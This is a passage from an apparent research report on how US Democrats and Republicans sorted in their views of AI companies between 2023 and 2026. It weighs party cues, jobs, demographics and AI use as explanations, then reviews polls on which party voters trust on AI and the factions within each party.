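| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 to 2025 | 46% to 51% | 59% to 50% | 52% to 50% |
| Little or no confidence in companies on AI | 2024 to 2026 | 59% to 65% | 60% to 53% | 59% to 59% |

From 2021 to 2023, concern rose by about the same amount in both parties, and Republicans stayed well ahead. Over the next two years, the total hardly moved, but Republicans became less concerned and Democrats more so, until the parties met at about 50%. The link between party and concern weakened in those years, which is the opposite of sorting. By this measure, Democrats had caught up with Republicans by June 2025 but had not yet become the more concerned party.

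The share of U.S. adults more concerned than excited about AI was 52% again in June 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks that figure down by age but not by party. Here too, the total stayed flat while groups within it changed a lot. Since 2023 the share has risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Younger voters lean Democratic, so the shifts by age and by party probably overlap.

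By the autumn of 2026, AP-NORC and YouGov surveys found Democrats more than 20 points ahead of Republicans in concern about the pace of AI and the seriousness of its risks. These results cannot extend Pew's series, because the questions measure stronger worry than being more concerned than excited. But they make it likely that Democrats have now overtaken Republicans in concern about AI.

The change in confidence in the companies between 2024 and 2026 was almost purely partisan sorting. The total stayed at 59%, while Democrats went from 59% to 65% and Republicans from 60% to 53%. A 1-point gap in one direction became a 12-point gap in the other, a change of 13 points. Pew usually questions 3,500 to 5,000 people about AI, and with samples of that size, a change in the gap of more than about 7 points is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for weighting. The same survey found an even larger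 reversal on trust in the government to regulate AI.

None of this establishes polarisation, which would have increased the shares at both ends of opinion. In Pew's series on concern, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 45% in 2021 to 37% in 2026, but the share who were more excited than concerned also fell, from 18% to 9%, so opinion moved only towards concern. The confidence question cannot settle the matter, because the published figure combines people with "not too much" confidence and people with none, so it would not change if a Democrat went from mild doubt to complete distrust.

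### Whether individuals changed their minds

Most polls question a fresh sample each time, so they show how each party's average moved but not which people changed their opinion or party. Fiorina lists three ways parties can sort by opinion: people can adopt their party's view, they can switch to the party that shares their view, or new voters can replace old ones over decades. Two years is too short for much replacement, which leaves the first two.

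Most of the change in Pew's figures on confidence must come from people who kept their party and changed their minds. Party switching could in principle account for the figures, but it would have to be large and one-sided. Suppose each party has 100 members, with 60 sceptics among the Republicans and 59 among the Democrats. To lower the Republican share to 53% by departures alone, about 15 Republicans would have to leave, all of them sceptics. To raise the Democratic share from 59% to 65%, about 17 sceptics would have to join. Some Americans did leave the Republican party in those years, but hardly one in seven, and not all of them were sceptics. Most of the studies Fiorina reviews likewise found that voters are more likely to change their views than their party.

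*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) tracked American workers by quarter using the Gallup Workforce Panel, which surveys the same group repeatedly. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats reported using AI frequently at work, compared with 25% of Republicans. This gap mostly reflected differences in education and jobs. It became statistically insignificant when comparing people with the same level of education, and it reversed after also accounting for occupation and industry.

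Fear of losing a job to AI was the exception. Through 2025 the parties' answers were statistically indistinguishable, but by the first quarter of 2026 a 4.2-point gap had opened, and it remained after accounting for differences in background. The gap is small, and a single quarter could mislead. Annenberg found an 18-point gap on a similar subject at about the same time, but its question asked workers how worried they were and included lost hours as well as lost jobs.

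In both the Gallup panel and Pew's figures on concern, opinion about AI itself split by party fairly late, in the second half of 2025 or after. Democrats' and Republicans' views of OpenAI had probably started to diverge by then, if Harris is right that the reversal has been steady since 2024. Voters may have taken sides on the companies first and on the technology's effects afterwards.

### The gap beside older party divisions

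Abortion is a useful comparison because ordinary Democrats and Republicans were slow to divide on it, and surveys have tracked the process for decades. Fiorina reports that in 1980 Democrats and Republicans differed by 10 points or less on whether abortion should always be a matter of personal choice, even among party activists. By 2012 the gap was about 20 points among weak partisans, about 40 among strong partisans, and wider still among donors and campaign workers.

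By that standard, the 12-point gap on confidence in AI companies is modest, close to the gap on abortion in the 1980s. The widest gaps in 2026, around 24 points on AI's risks and on regulation, approach the division among weak partisans in 2012. No gap on AI comes near the 76 points that separated the parties on Trump's handling of his job. If AI follows the pattern of abortion, the gap will be larger among primary voters and donors, whom legislators hear from more, than among ordinary voters.

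AI companies have divided voters much faster than abortion did. After the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling on abortion, partisans in the public took nearly two decades to line up clearly with their parties. Pew's partisan gap on AI companies went from nothing to 12 points in two years. Republicans were the party more concerned about AI as recently as 2023, so the gap could change direction again.

The parties disagree about AI companies, but majorities of both have little or no confidence in them. In February 2026, 53% of Republicans held that view, even after two years in which their party had warmed to the industry. On abortion, by contrast, majorities of strong partisans took opposite sides in 2012. That year, 60% of strong Democrats thought abortion should always be a personal choice, while 61% of strong Republicans would have banned it entirely or allowed it only after rape or incest or to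 save the woman's life.

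## Why party voters' views of AI companies moved

Between 2024 and 2026 Democrats lost confidence in AI companies and Republicans gained it, and most of those voters must have changed their minds without changing party. Four explanations are possible. Voters may have followed party cues, which are signals from party leaders about the party's position on an issue. They may have acted on material interest, such as fear for a job or anger at an electricity bill. The parties may differ because their members differ in age, sex and education. Or voters may have judged AI from their own use of it, and Democrats use it more than Republicans.

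Several of these can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Which party should be more hostile in 2026 | Should the party gap be different for OpenAI and Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Party cues | Democrats, because Trump embraced the industry | Yes, if party leaders treat the two differently |
| Material interest | Whichever party's voters stand to lose more | Hardly, because the products threaten the same jobs |
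| Make-up of the parties | Whichever party has more members from wary groups | Hardly, because the same groups judge both |
| Experience of AI | Republicans, who use it less, if use makes people like it | Only if one party's voters prefer one company's product |

### How a party cue changes an opinion

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people have no finished opinion on most issues. They have various considerations, meaning reasons to think well or badly of something, and they answer pollsters based on whichever ones come to mind.

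A cue changes that stock in stages. A politician takes a side in public, and some voters hear about it. They accept or reject the message, often based on the politician's party. Each message they accept joins the stock, so their next answer is more likely to agree with it.

A simple model shows why weakly held views move most. Suppose a voter has *n* considerations about AI companies, *b* of them bad, and answers from one picked at random. The chance of a hostile answer is *b*/*n*. If the voter then accepts *k* new bad considerations, it becomes

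$$\frac{b+k}{n+k}$$

If a voter has one good and one bad consideration about AI companies, two new negative messages raise the bad share from 50% to 75%. If the voter has ten of each, the same two messages raise it only to about 55%. People who ignore politics altogether also have few considerations, but they seldom hear the messages, so the largest shifts often come from people who follow the news a little.

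Most people's views on AI rest on little knowledge of it. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Asked how the language models behind chatbots work, 24% chose the right answer from three options, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In March 2026, voters ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance, though it was rising faster than any other, according to *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a Blue Rose Research study for the climate campaign America Is All In. Voters take cues from their parties especially when the public can't easily judge the science, as *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues about climate, and AI is at least as hard to judge.

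Voters may agree with their leaders because they adopted the leaders' positions or because they chose leaders they already agreed with. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used surveys that questioned the same people several times to try to find out which came first. He found that voters mostly chose a politician first and adopted the politician's positions afterwards.

For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump favoured the liberal side of a policy and others that he favoured the conservative side. They could do this because he had often backed both liberal and conservative positions. Republicans moved toward whichever side they were told he favoured, and those who knew little about politics were among the most likely to move. This would help explain why Republicans, who spent the late 2010s complaining about Silicon Valley,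 warmed to it so quickly once Trump had.

The source of a message matters even when the message is factual. In the experiment in *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, accurate information reduced people's belief that vaccines were harmful only when it came from someone in their own party.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* combines a survey of legislators with case studies and finds that AI policy had broad early support in both parties, partly because neither party had yet set a position for its members to follow.

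### The climate precedent

Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that scepticism, including among Republicans, tended to change with the messages of party leaders, especially Democratic ones. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of scepticism for 2001 to 2014 and a yearly one going back to 1986, and used automated analysis of news coverage to track possible causes.

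Political scientists call a signal from the opposing party an out-party cue. People who dislike a party can treat its support for a cause as a reason to doubt the cause, even if their own leaders have not told them to.

News coverage and opinion can also move together because the same event drives both, so Merkley and Stecula added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Its workers are not representative of the country, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

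Party leaders cannot shape opinion this way on every subject. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives doubted global warming largely because of what political leaders said about it. Their doubts about evolution were unrelated to how much political news they followed. Those doubts presumably rested on religious beliefs, which people hold more firmly and learn from other sources. Few people have similarly firm beliefs on which to base their opinion of OpenAI.

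The parties' roles are reversed on AI, with Trump as its prominent supporter and Democratic voters backing away from it. Pew's figures on confidence in AI companies are consistent with voters both following their own party's leaders and reacting against the other party's, since Republican doubt fell about as much as Democratic doubt rose. If voters only followed their own leaders, the Democratic shift would be harder to explain, because no Democrat sent as strong a signal as Trump did.

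That signal could only have worked if voters noticed it. In Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult ran in December among 1,800 registered voters, 54% thought the Trump administration was too close to Big Tech and often put the companies first, while 26% thought it made decisions based on what was best for the country. Asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policy, 49% chose Big Tech and 7% chose ordinary consumers and families. These figures are probably a little high, because the sponsor is a critic of Big Tech and the questionnaire mentioned a White House dinner for technology executives and Trump's order against state AI laws just before asking. The published results aren't broken down by party, so they don't show whether Republicans minded the closeness or noticed it less.

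By early 2026, voters' opinions on AI had only partly divided along party lines. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, answers on AI regulation were less polarised than answers on the other seven. Voters usually split by party when a question names both leaders, so the unusually small split suggests that many had not yet connected AI regulation with either of them.

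### Experiments that put Trump's name on an AI policy

If out-party cues matter, Democrats should like an AI policy less when they hear that it is Trump's. POLITICO and the polling firm Public First tested something close to this in a January 2026 survey of 2,093 adults (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers*). One question was about a plan to build more data centres in the United States and did not name anyone. Another was about a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centres across the country.

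Support among Harris voters fell from 49% in the neutral version to 28% in the Trump version. Among people undecided about the midterms, it fell from 36% to 15%. Women's support fell 15 points and men's fell 12. Even if only 300 Harris voters answered each version, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 8 points, so it almost certainly doesn't explain the 21-point drop.

The cause of the drop is less certain, because the second question added AI as well as Trump. Barry Rabe, a public policy professor whom Plautz and Marshall quote, thinks both words are politically loaded but that Trump's name is more toxic to these groups. Plautz and Marshall don't say whether Public First split its sample at random between the two versions. If the same people answered both, some may have changed their answer because they noticed the new wording.

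A poll by Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, has a weaker design but found a similar result. The group first described a bill to stop states from regulating AI without mentioning who was behind it, and Democrats opposed the bill by 57% to 30%. It then told 747 Democrats that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the main people proposing the bill, and asked what Democratic leaders should do. 71% wanted them to oppose it and 14% to support it. A Democrat might like a bill and still want party leaders to fight Trump over it, so the 14-point rise in opposition may partly reflect the different question as well as a change of opinion.

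In a cleaner design, Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments that randomly varied which party supported a hypothetical free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party backed it. As with AI policy, few people already have a view on a hypothetical trade deal.

Messages about AI also change opinion without a party label, but the effect is smaller and works differently. Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned people to read either a statement by a fictitious politician with no stated party or no statement. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, a balanced one raised it by 4.0, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who had started out optimistic, and the optimistic one on people who had started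 out pessimistic, so the statements narrowed differences of opinion. Party labels widen them because voters can accept or reject the same message depending on its source. Sorting by party is therefore hard to explain by the content of the AI debate alone.

The experiment also shows that people may not act on the views they state. About 43% of people told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition on the subject, but about 3% of the sample did.

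Party cues seem to have less effect on issues that people care about. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each discussed an issue they chose with a chatbot. The chatbot was randomly assigned to pose as a Democrat or a Republican and to agree or disagree with them. People whose chatbot posed as a member of the other party and agreed with them felt about 11% less polarised toward the parties, but the effect had faded a month later. Participants' own positions on the issue did not measurably change in any condition. A chatbot is a much weaker source than a president, so this is only indirect support for the idea that cues work best on weakly held views. If that idea is right, cues about AI companies will lose force as voters come to care about AI, and the divisions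 that exist by then will be harder to undo.

### Jobs, electricity bills and the make-up of the parties

Democrats' jobs are slightly more exposed to AI than Republicans' jobs. Bloom and Makridis scored occupations by how many of their tasks AI could speed up, and in late 2025 Democrats averaged 0.459 and Republicans 0.433. But the gap was almost as large in the spring of 2024, at 0.465 to 0.443, so it can't explain why opinion changed. Democrats also felt only slightly more threatened in 2025, when 14.1% of them and 13.1% of Republicans thought their job was likely to disappear within five years because of technology.

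Electricity bills do not explain the gap any better, though they matter a lot to opinion overall. In the POLITICO poll, an extra $10 a month on energy bills halved support for a local data centre, and higher prices and blackouts were the main worries in both parties. In a YouGov survey described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, quality of life mattered more than any other factor. That also seems a poor explanation of the gap, since neighbours of either party would suffer the same noise and traffic.

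In January 2026, the two parties' voters had similar views on having a data centre within three miles of home. By July, 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed one, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. New local burdens are unlikely to explain a 20-point gap that opened in six months, because they would have had to fall overwhelmingly on Democrats.

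Party can also shape what people think their interests are. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, in which people's beliefs about who would win and lose from AI lined up with their political preferences. Those who saw a threat to workers wanted rules to slow job losses, while optimists preferred retraining. A Democrat who fears for office jobs may have got that fear from her work or her party, and a survey taken once cannot separate the two.

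Gender explains a little of the gap between the parties. Men view the industry more favourably than women do, and they made up 60% of the Republican workers in the Gallup panel but 46% of the Democrats. In the POLITICO poll, men were 17 points more likely than women to support building data centres, so a 14-point difference in the share of men would produce a gap of only about 2.4 points (0.14 × 17) between the parties. The actual gap between Trump and Harris voters on the neutral question was 12 points.

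Education, by contrast, should make Democrats the friendlier party. Among those workers, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans, and graduates view AI more favourably, according to Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*.

Axios suggests that age explains some of the shift, because younger voters lean left and worry about entry-level jobs. In its polling with Harris, 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm people like them in work and pay, compared with 33% of millennials. But even a sharp change among young adults moves a whole party only slightly. If adults under 30 make up 22% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans, the 13-point rise in their concern since 2023 would have added about 3 points to the Democratic total and 2 points to the Republican one. That 1-point difference is small compared with the 14 points by which the parties moved relative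 to each other in Pew's figures on concern between 2023 and 2025.

### Heavier use in the more hostile party

Bloom and Makridis report that 27.8% of Democratic workers and 22.5% of Republican workers used AI at least several times a week in the last quarter of 2025. The gap had grown from 3.6 points in the spring of 2024 to 5.3 points, while Democrats were becoming more hostile to AI companies. If using AI made people like the companies behind it, and nothing else affected their views, Democrats should have warmed to them faster than Republicans.

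Experience with AI may still affect individuals' views. Anthropic's survey and Navigator Research both found that people who use AI often view it more favourably, though partly because people who like it choose to use it. But this effect makes little difference between the parties. Even if frequent users' net rating of AI were 40 points higher than everyone else's, which is a generous assumption, the 5.3-point larger share of frequent users among Democrats would make them only about 2 points warmer than Republicans overall. In December 2025, Navigator's net ratings were +2 among Democrats and +17 among Republicans. Democrats were therefore 15 points cooler instead of 2 points warmer, and something else has to account for that difference of about 17 points.

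Among workers with similar backgrounds and jobs, Bloom and Makridis found Democrats 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to be frequent AI users. This weakens the argument that Democrats became hostile because they used AI at work and saw what it could do to their jobs. The small difference could mean that hostile Democrats avoid AI a little when they have the choice, though Republicans may also just do different tasks within the same broad occupations.

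Republicans rate OpenAI much higher than Democrats do, although using ChatGPT should have turned them against the company. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, researchers asked Americans to judge the political slant of answers from different companies' models. Respondents from both parties thought OpenAI's models leaned left more than any other company's, about four times as much as Google's, and Republicans saw the stronger slant. Republicans' view of OpenAI must come from something other than its chatbot's politics, unless most of them use ChatGPT for nonpolitical tasks and never notice a slant.

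### Anthropic as a test

Anthropic and OpenAI sell chatbots and coding tools that threaten the same office jobs. Yet OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris poll differed by 12 points between the parties, and Anthropic's by only 1. If fear for jobs had turned Democrats against AI companies, both companies should have lost standing with them. Partisan gaps also widened for TikTok and X, which threaten few office jobs. The larger shares of young people and women among Democrats don't explain the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI either, because those shares are the same whichever company the poll asks about.

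Party cues fit this pattern better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a guest at Trump's dinner for technology executives in September 2025. Early in 2026, Anthropic "infuriated" the administration, in Axios's words, by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Voters who judge companies by their political allies had reason to view OpenAI and Anthropic differently.

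But cue theory predicts that once Trump's officials had attacked Anthropic, Democrats would rate it much higher than Republicans did, the reverse of the pattern for OpenAI. They did not, perhaps because most raters answered during the dispute with the Pentagon, before the designation. These raters may have known that Anthropic was not one of Trump's allies without having heard that it was one of his targets. A 1-point gap is about what one would expect if voters had heard few party signals of either kind about the company, or if its support was partway through shifting from one party to the other.

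Harris first included Anthropic in its ranking in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), so there is no earlier score to show whether the company had moved. John Gerzema of Harris was therefore describing where Anthropic stood when he called it the exception among AI firms that had shifted to the right.

The people who knew Anthropic well enough to rate it were also unusually educated and Democratic. They were probably more often male too, since men in the Caltech survey were about 12 points more likely than women to have heard of the company. Many probably used its products at work. If so, the small gap could come from satisfied customers in both parties, which would support the experience explanation. ChatGPT reaches a much wider public. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51% had heard of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, even after months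 of news about the dispute.

So the Anthropic result is fairly strong evidence against job fears or party make-up as the main cause of hostility toward particular companies, but only slight evidence for cues over experience. A much better test would ask the same people about both companies and about which products they use.

### What remains unidentified

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly attaches a party label to a named AI company. The evidence that party cues affect opinion comes from data centres, a bill on state laws and subjects other than AI, and people may judge a company differently from a policy. A direct test would tell one random group that Trump had praised OpenAI, another that a leading Democrat had, and a third nothing, then do the same with Anthropic and an invented firm. The registered experiment *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*,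 due to run from August to November 2026, randomly prompts people to think about different parts of their identity before they divide $100 among organisations. It could show whether identity affects how people see AI's consequences, but not how a president's endorsement affects their view of a company.

Even a clear result from a survey experiment would measure only the effect of one message minutes after people read it. The effects Kim and colleagues found had mostly faded within a month. The shift in Pew's figures took two years, during which voters heard such messages repeatedly from politicians, friends and the news. A survey experiment cannot reproduce that repeated exposure.

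It is also unclear how much of the change is about AI companies. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, and Pew found an even larger reversal on trust in the government to regulate AI. A Democrat with no view of OpenAI's politics might doubt that the company will behave responsibly because she doubts that Trump's officials would stop it from misbehaving. This explanation doesn't easily account for the 1-point gap on Anthropic, which the same officials regulate, but that gap was measured in the middle of a dispute and is weak evidence against it. If the explanation is right, Democrats' confidence in the companies should recover under a Democratic president, even if the companies keep the same political allies.

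## Which party voters trust on AI, and the divisions inside each party

Democratic voters now doubt AI companies more than Republican voters do, but that doesn't mean the public wants Democrats to deal with the companies. Political scientists distinguish what a party's members think about an issue from issue ownership, which a party has when voters in general think it would handle the issue better. John Petrocik, who set out the theory in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), argued that campaigns seldom change voters' minds about which party is better on which issue. Candidates therefore talk about issues where their party already has the better reputation, such as health care for Democrats and crime for Republicans.

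Such reputations usually take decades to build, but Petrocik wrote that a party out of power can gain one quickly when voters blame the governing party for a bad economy or a failing war and assume its opponents would do better. He likened this advantage to a lease because it lasts only as long as the bad record does.

A good reputation wins few votes on an issue that few people care about. Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act. If a share *s* of voters decide on one issue, and shares *D* and *R* of them trust the Democrats and the Republicans on it, the Democrats' net gain is roughly

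$$s \times (D - R)$$

This assumes that people who care about an issue trust the parties in the same proportions as everyone else. That is often wrong, but the exercise shows why a large lead can matter very little.

### The polls on trust

In a New York Times/Siena poll from mid-September 2026, AI was the only subject on which Republicans led. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. Days later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described "a significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters. Rasmussen's polls often favour Republicans, so a Democratic lead is more believable than it would be from a progressive pollster, but the public summary doesn't give the size of the lead.

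At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats 13 points ahead on AI among registered voters. Navigator Research, a progressive project, found them 9 points ahead in early October, though more people chose neither party than chose either one. Fox News (2026) had found a 5-point Democratic lead in April.

| Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, no difference or unsure | Democratic lead |
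|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | December 2025 | 23% | 25% | 52% | −2 |
| Fox News | April 2026 | 51% | 46% | 3% | 5 |
| New York Times/Siena, in Rothschild | September 2026 | 40% | 42% | 18% | −2 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 13 |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | 32% | 23% | 44% | 9 |

The largest differences between the polls come from the answer choices they offered. Almost everyone in the Fox News poll picked a party, while Navigator counted people who trusted neither. A voter who doubts both parties but mildly prefers Democrats would probably count as trusting Democrats in the Fox poll and be among the 44% who trusted neither in Navigator's.

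That doesn't explain the disagreement between the Times and Quinnipiac polls. Their Democratic shares are nearly identical, at 40% and 42%, but the Republican share is 42% in the Times poll and 29% in Quinnipiac's. The share who chose no party was also 11 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll. Some lukewarm Republicans plausibly named their own party in the Times poll and no party in Quinnipiac's. Trump was also in the news throughout September for attacking AI "doomers" online and telling companies to regulate themselves, so some of these voters may have cooled on his party between the two polls.

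Naming Trump could also matter. Navigator's October report describes the Republican choice as "Trump and Republicans", and mentioning his name had sharply reduced support for data centres in POLITICO's January experiment. A difference between registered and likely voters is a weaker explanation, because Democrats led in both Rasmussen's poll of likely voters and Quinnipiac's poll of registered voters.

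Chance accounts for the small leads. The two shares in a trust question come from the same sample, so a person who moves from one party to the other changes the lead by twice as much as either share. The margin of error on the lead is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{D+R-(D-R)^2}{n}}$$

In the Fox poll of 1,001 voters, the margin of error on the lead is 6.1 points, more than the 5-point lead itself. A poll of 1,000 voters with Quinnipiac's results would have a margin of about 5 points on the lead, or 7 with a generous allowance for weighting, so the Democrats' 13-point lead there is almost certainly real. The lead in Navigator's October poll is probably real too.

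Even a real lead on AI does not show that Democrats own the issue, because voters who prefer a party in general will tend to prefer it on AI too. In the same Quinnipiac poll, voters preferred Democratic control of the House by 12 points. Democrats led on the six other issues by an average of 11 points, ranging from 3 on immigration to 24 on health care. Health care looks like an issue that Democrats own, but their 13-point lead on AI is about what a general preference for the party would produce. In the Times poll, they did worse on AI than on any other issue.

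Voters also seem not to know what the parties would do. On AI, 16% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on the other issues, and another 13% volunteered that there was no difference between the parties. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people to compare Kamala Harris with Trump, 24% thought she would have done about as well as he had on AI regulation, the highest share for any policy area. The share was 22% among both Democrats and Republicans. In March, NBC News found that voters didn't think either party was doing a good job on AI policy (Smith (2026), in *Poll*).

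### Disapproval of Trump, and a poll without a named sponsor

Voters have a clearer opinion of Trump's own record on AI. A survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, published as *Trump and AI* (2026), found that 19% approved of his handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 23% thought he had handled AI well and 57% poorly, 7 points worse than in March. In Navigator's October survey, 33% approved and 52% disapproved. A November Reuters/Ipsos poll, described in EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*, found 26% approval and 56% disapproval. Disapproval was between 52% and 57% in all four polls, while approval ranged from 19% to 33%, largely because the share without an opinion also varied.

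*More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) lists AI with the Iran war and tariffs as subjects on which the president is at odds with voters. Democrats have gained only part of what he has lost. More than half of voters disapprove of his handling of AI, but between 32% and 42% trust Democrats with it, and only 22% approved of congressional Democrats' work in Quinnipiac's poll. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that both Congress and the administration take AI's risks too lightly. At most, Democrats hold what Petrocik calls a lease on AI, a temporary advantage that could end when Trump leaves office, or sooner, now that they will run Congress and share the blame.

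The September survey of 1,007 voters needs more caution than the others because its published results don't name the sponsor. Its method note closely resembles the one in AIPI's *Generic Toplines* (2026), and a separate AIPI survey in June had the same number of respondents. But the note in *AI Principles* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, is almost the same too, so the similar wording may come from a polling firm that both groups hire. AIPI is the most likely sponsor, and it is safest to treat the survey as an advocacy group's poll.

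The survey also asked voters what they prioritised most on AI, and 76% chose safety and 12% innovation. Safety came first for 80% of Democrats, 73% of Republicans and 77% of independents. The survey's sponsor wants safety rules, but organisations with other interests found much the same. In one poll, 80% of voters would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and 19% the reverse (Fox News). Gallup (2025) found that 80% of adults, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, thought the government should keep rules on safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Gallup's partner in that survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had little reason to want that answer, since Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, founded the think tank to help the United States stay ahead of China in technology.

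People readily say they favour safety, and none of these questions mentioned a downside beyond slower progress. The answers still show a gap between Republican voters' own priorities and those they attribute to Trump. In the September survey, 73% of Republicans put safety first but only 28% thought Trump did, so at least 45% held a priority that they did not attribute to him. Even so, only 18% of Republicans disapproved of his handling of AI. Another 42% were unsure and 40% approved, compared with 77% who approved of his presidency as a whole.

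### Republicans: the industry's allies, populists and security hawks

Trump leads the Republicans who side with the industry. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. David Sacks has argued against new rules from inside the administration, and in 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal regulations. These Republicans think regulation would slow American companies and help China.

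Populist Republicans distrust large companies and worry about what AI will do to jobs, children and towns. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis opposes Trump's efforts to override state AI laws. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), DeSantis pushed for an AI "bill of rights" that failed, and the administration told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill in their state. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that companies submit advanced models to federal testing before release.

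Some of the anger behind this position comes from parents. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, quotes a parent who wrote that ChatGPT had "brainwashed our teen" and turned her against her family. The report didn't formally code the survey's written comments, but it found dozens of hostile ones and very few positive ones. People who volunteer a comment at the end of a survey are probably angrier than those who don't. Still, this hostility is toward a company's conduct, and a Republican president's friendship with the company may not soften it.

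National-security conservatives want American companies to lead in AI and the government to monitor them closely. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana sponsored a bill in 2025 to make chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren supported it. Republican voters share both concerns. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats.

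Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters in May and found that 83% were concerned that adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI. It also found that 77% supported federal testing of models before release and 13% opposed it. The sponsor lobbies for AI safeguards, and its question described testing as a plan Trump was considering. Republicans tend to move toward a plan when told it is Trump's, so the 77% may reflect loyalty to him as well as concern about AI. The poll may therefore be stronger evidence that Republican voters would follow Trump toward regulation than that they would defy him to get it.

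Security hawks who favour testing have no particular reason to defend a lab that refuses the Pentagon, because they want the state to control powerful AI and a company's own limits on military use reduce that control. Populists might object to punishing a company for refusing to help with surveillance, but many of them dislike the company anyway.

In May, Politico found Trump's voters split over his AI agenda, mainly because they disagreed about job losses and the threat from China. Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, who has since left the White House, told the paper that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the case for no regulation. Republicans also view the executives differently. In Navigator's October survey, Elon Musk's net favourability among Republicans was +31 and Mark Zuckerberg's was −12, although both have courted Trump.

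Republican opinion of AI itself may be unsettled, or it may just be hard to measure. Navigator found Republicans evenly divided in September, at 47% favourable and 48% unfavourable, but clearly favourable a month later, at 54% to 39%. Each survey included perhaps 350 Republicans, so the 16-point change in net favourability could be due to chance. October's result was close to the previous December's, which makes September, a month of alarming news about AI, the outlier.

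### Democrats: labour, civil liberties and growth

Rothschild describes Democrats as "all over the map" on AI, eager to stress its urgency but without a common plan.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, speaks for those who see AI mainly as a threat to workers. In December 2025 he called for a national halt to building new data centres. Warren is closer to the anti-monopoly Democrats, who object to the companies' size and power and fear that a few of them will control the technology. Labour and anti-monopoly Democrats usually vote together, and neither group's objections depend on how careful a lab is, because a safe model can still eliminate jobs and a responsible company can still be too powerful.

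Civil libertarians care more about what governments do with AI. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon has for years sponsored a bill with Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican, to stop federal agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. AI makes such data much more useful, because a model can search and connect more records than any team of analysts could read. Civil libertarians have the most direct reason of any group in either party to sympathise with a lab that refuses to help with mass surveillance, but that sympathy would not help a lab punished over something else.

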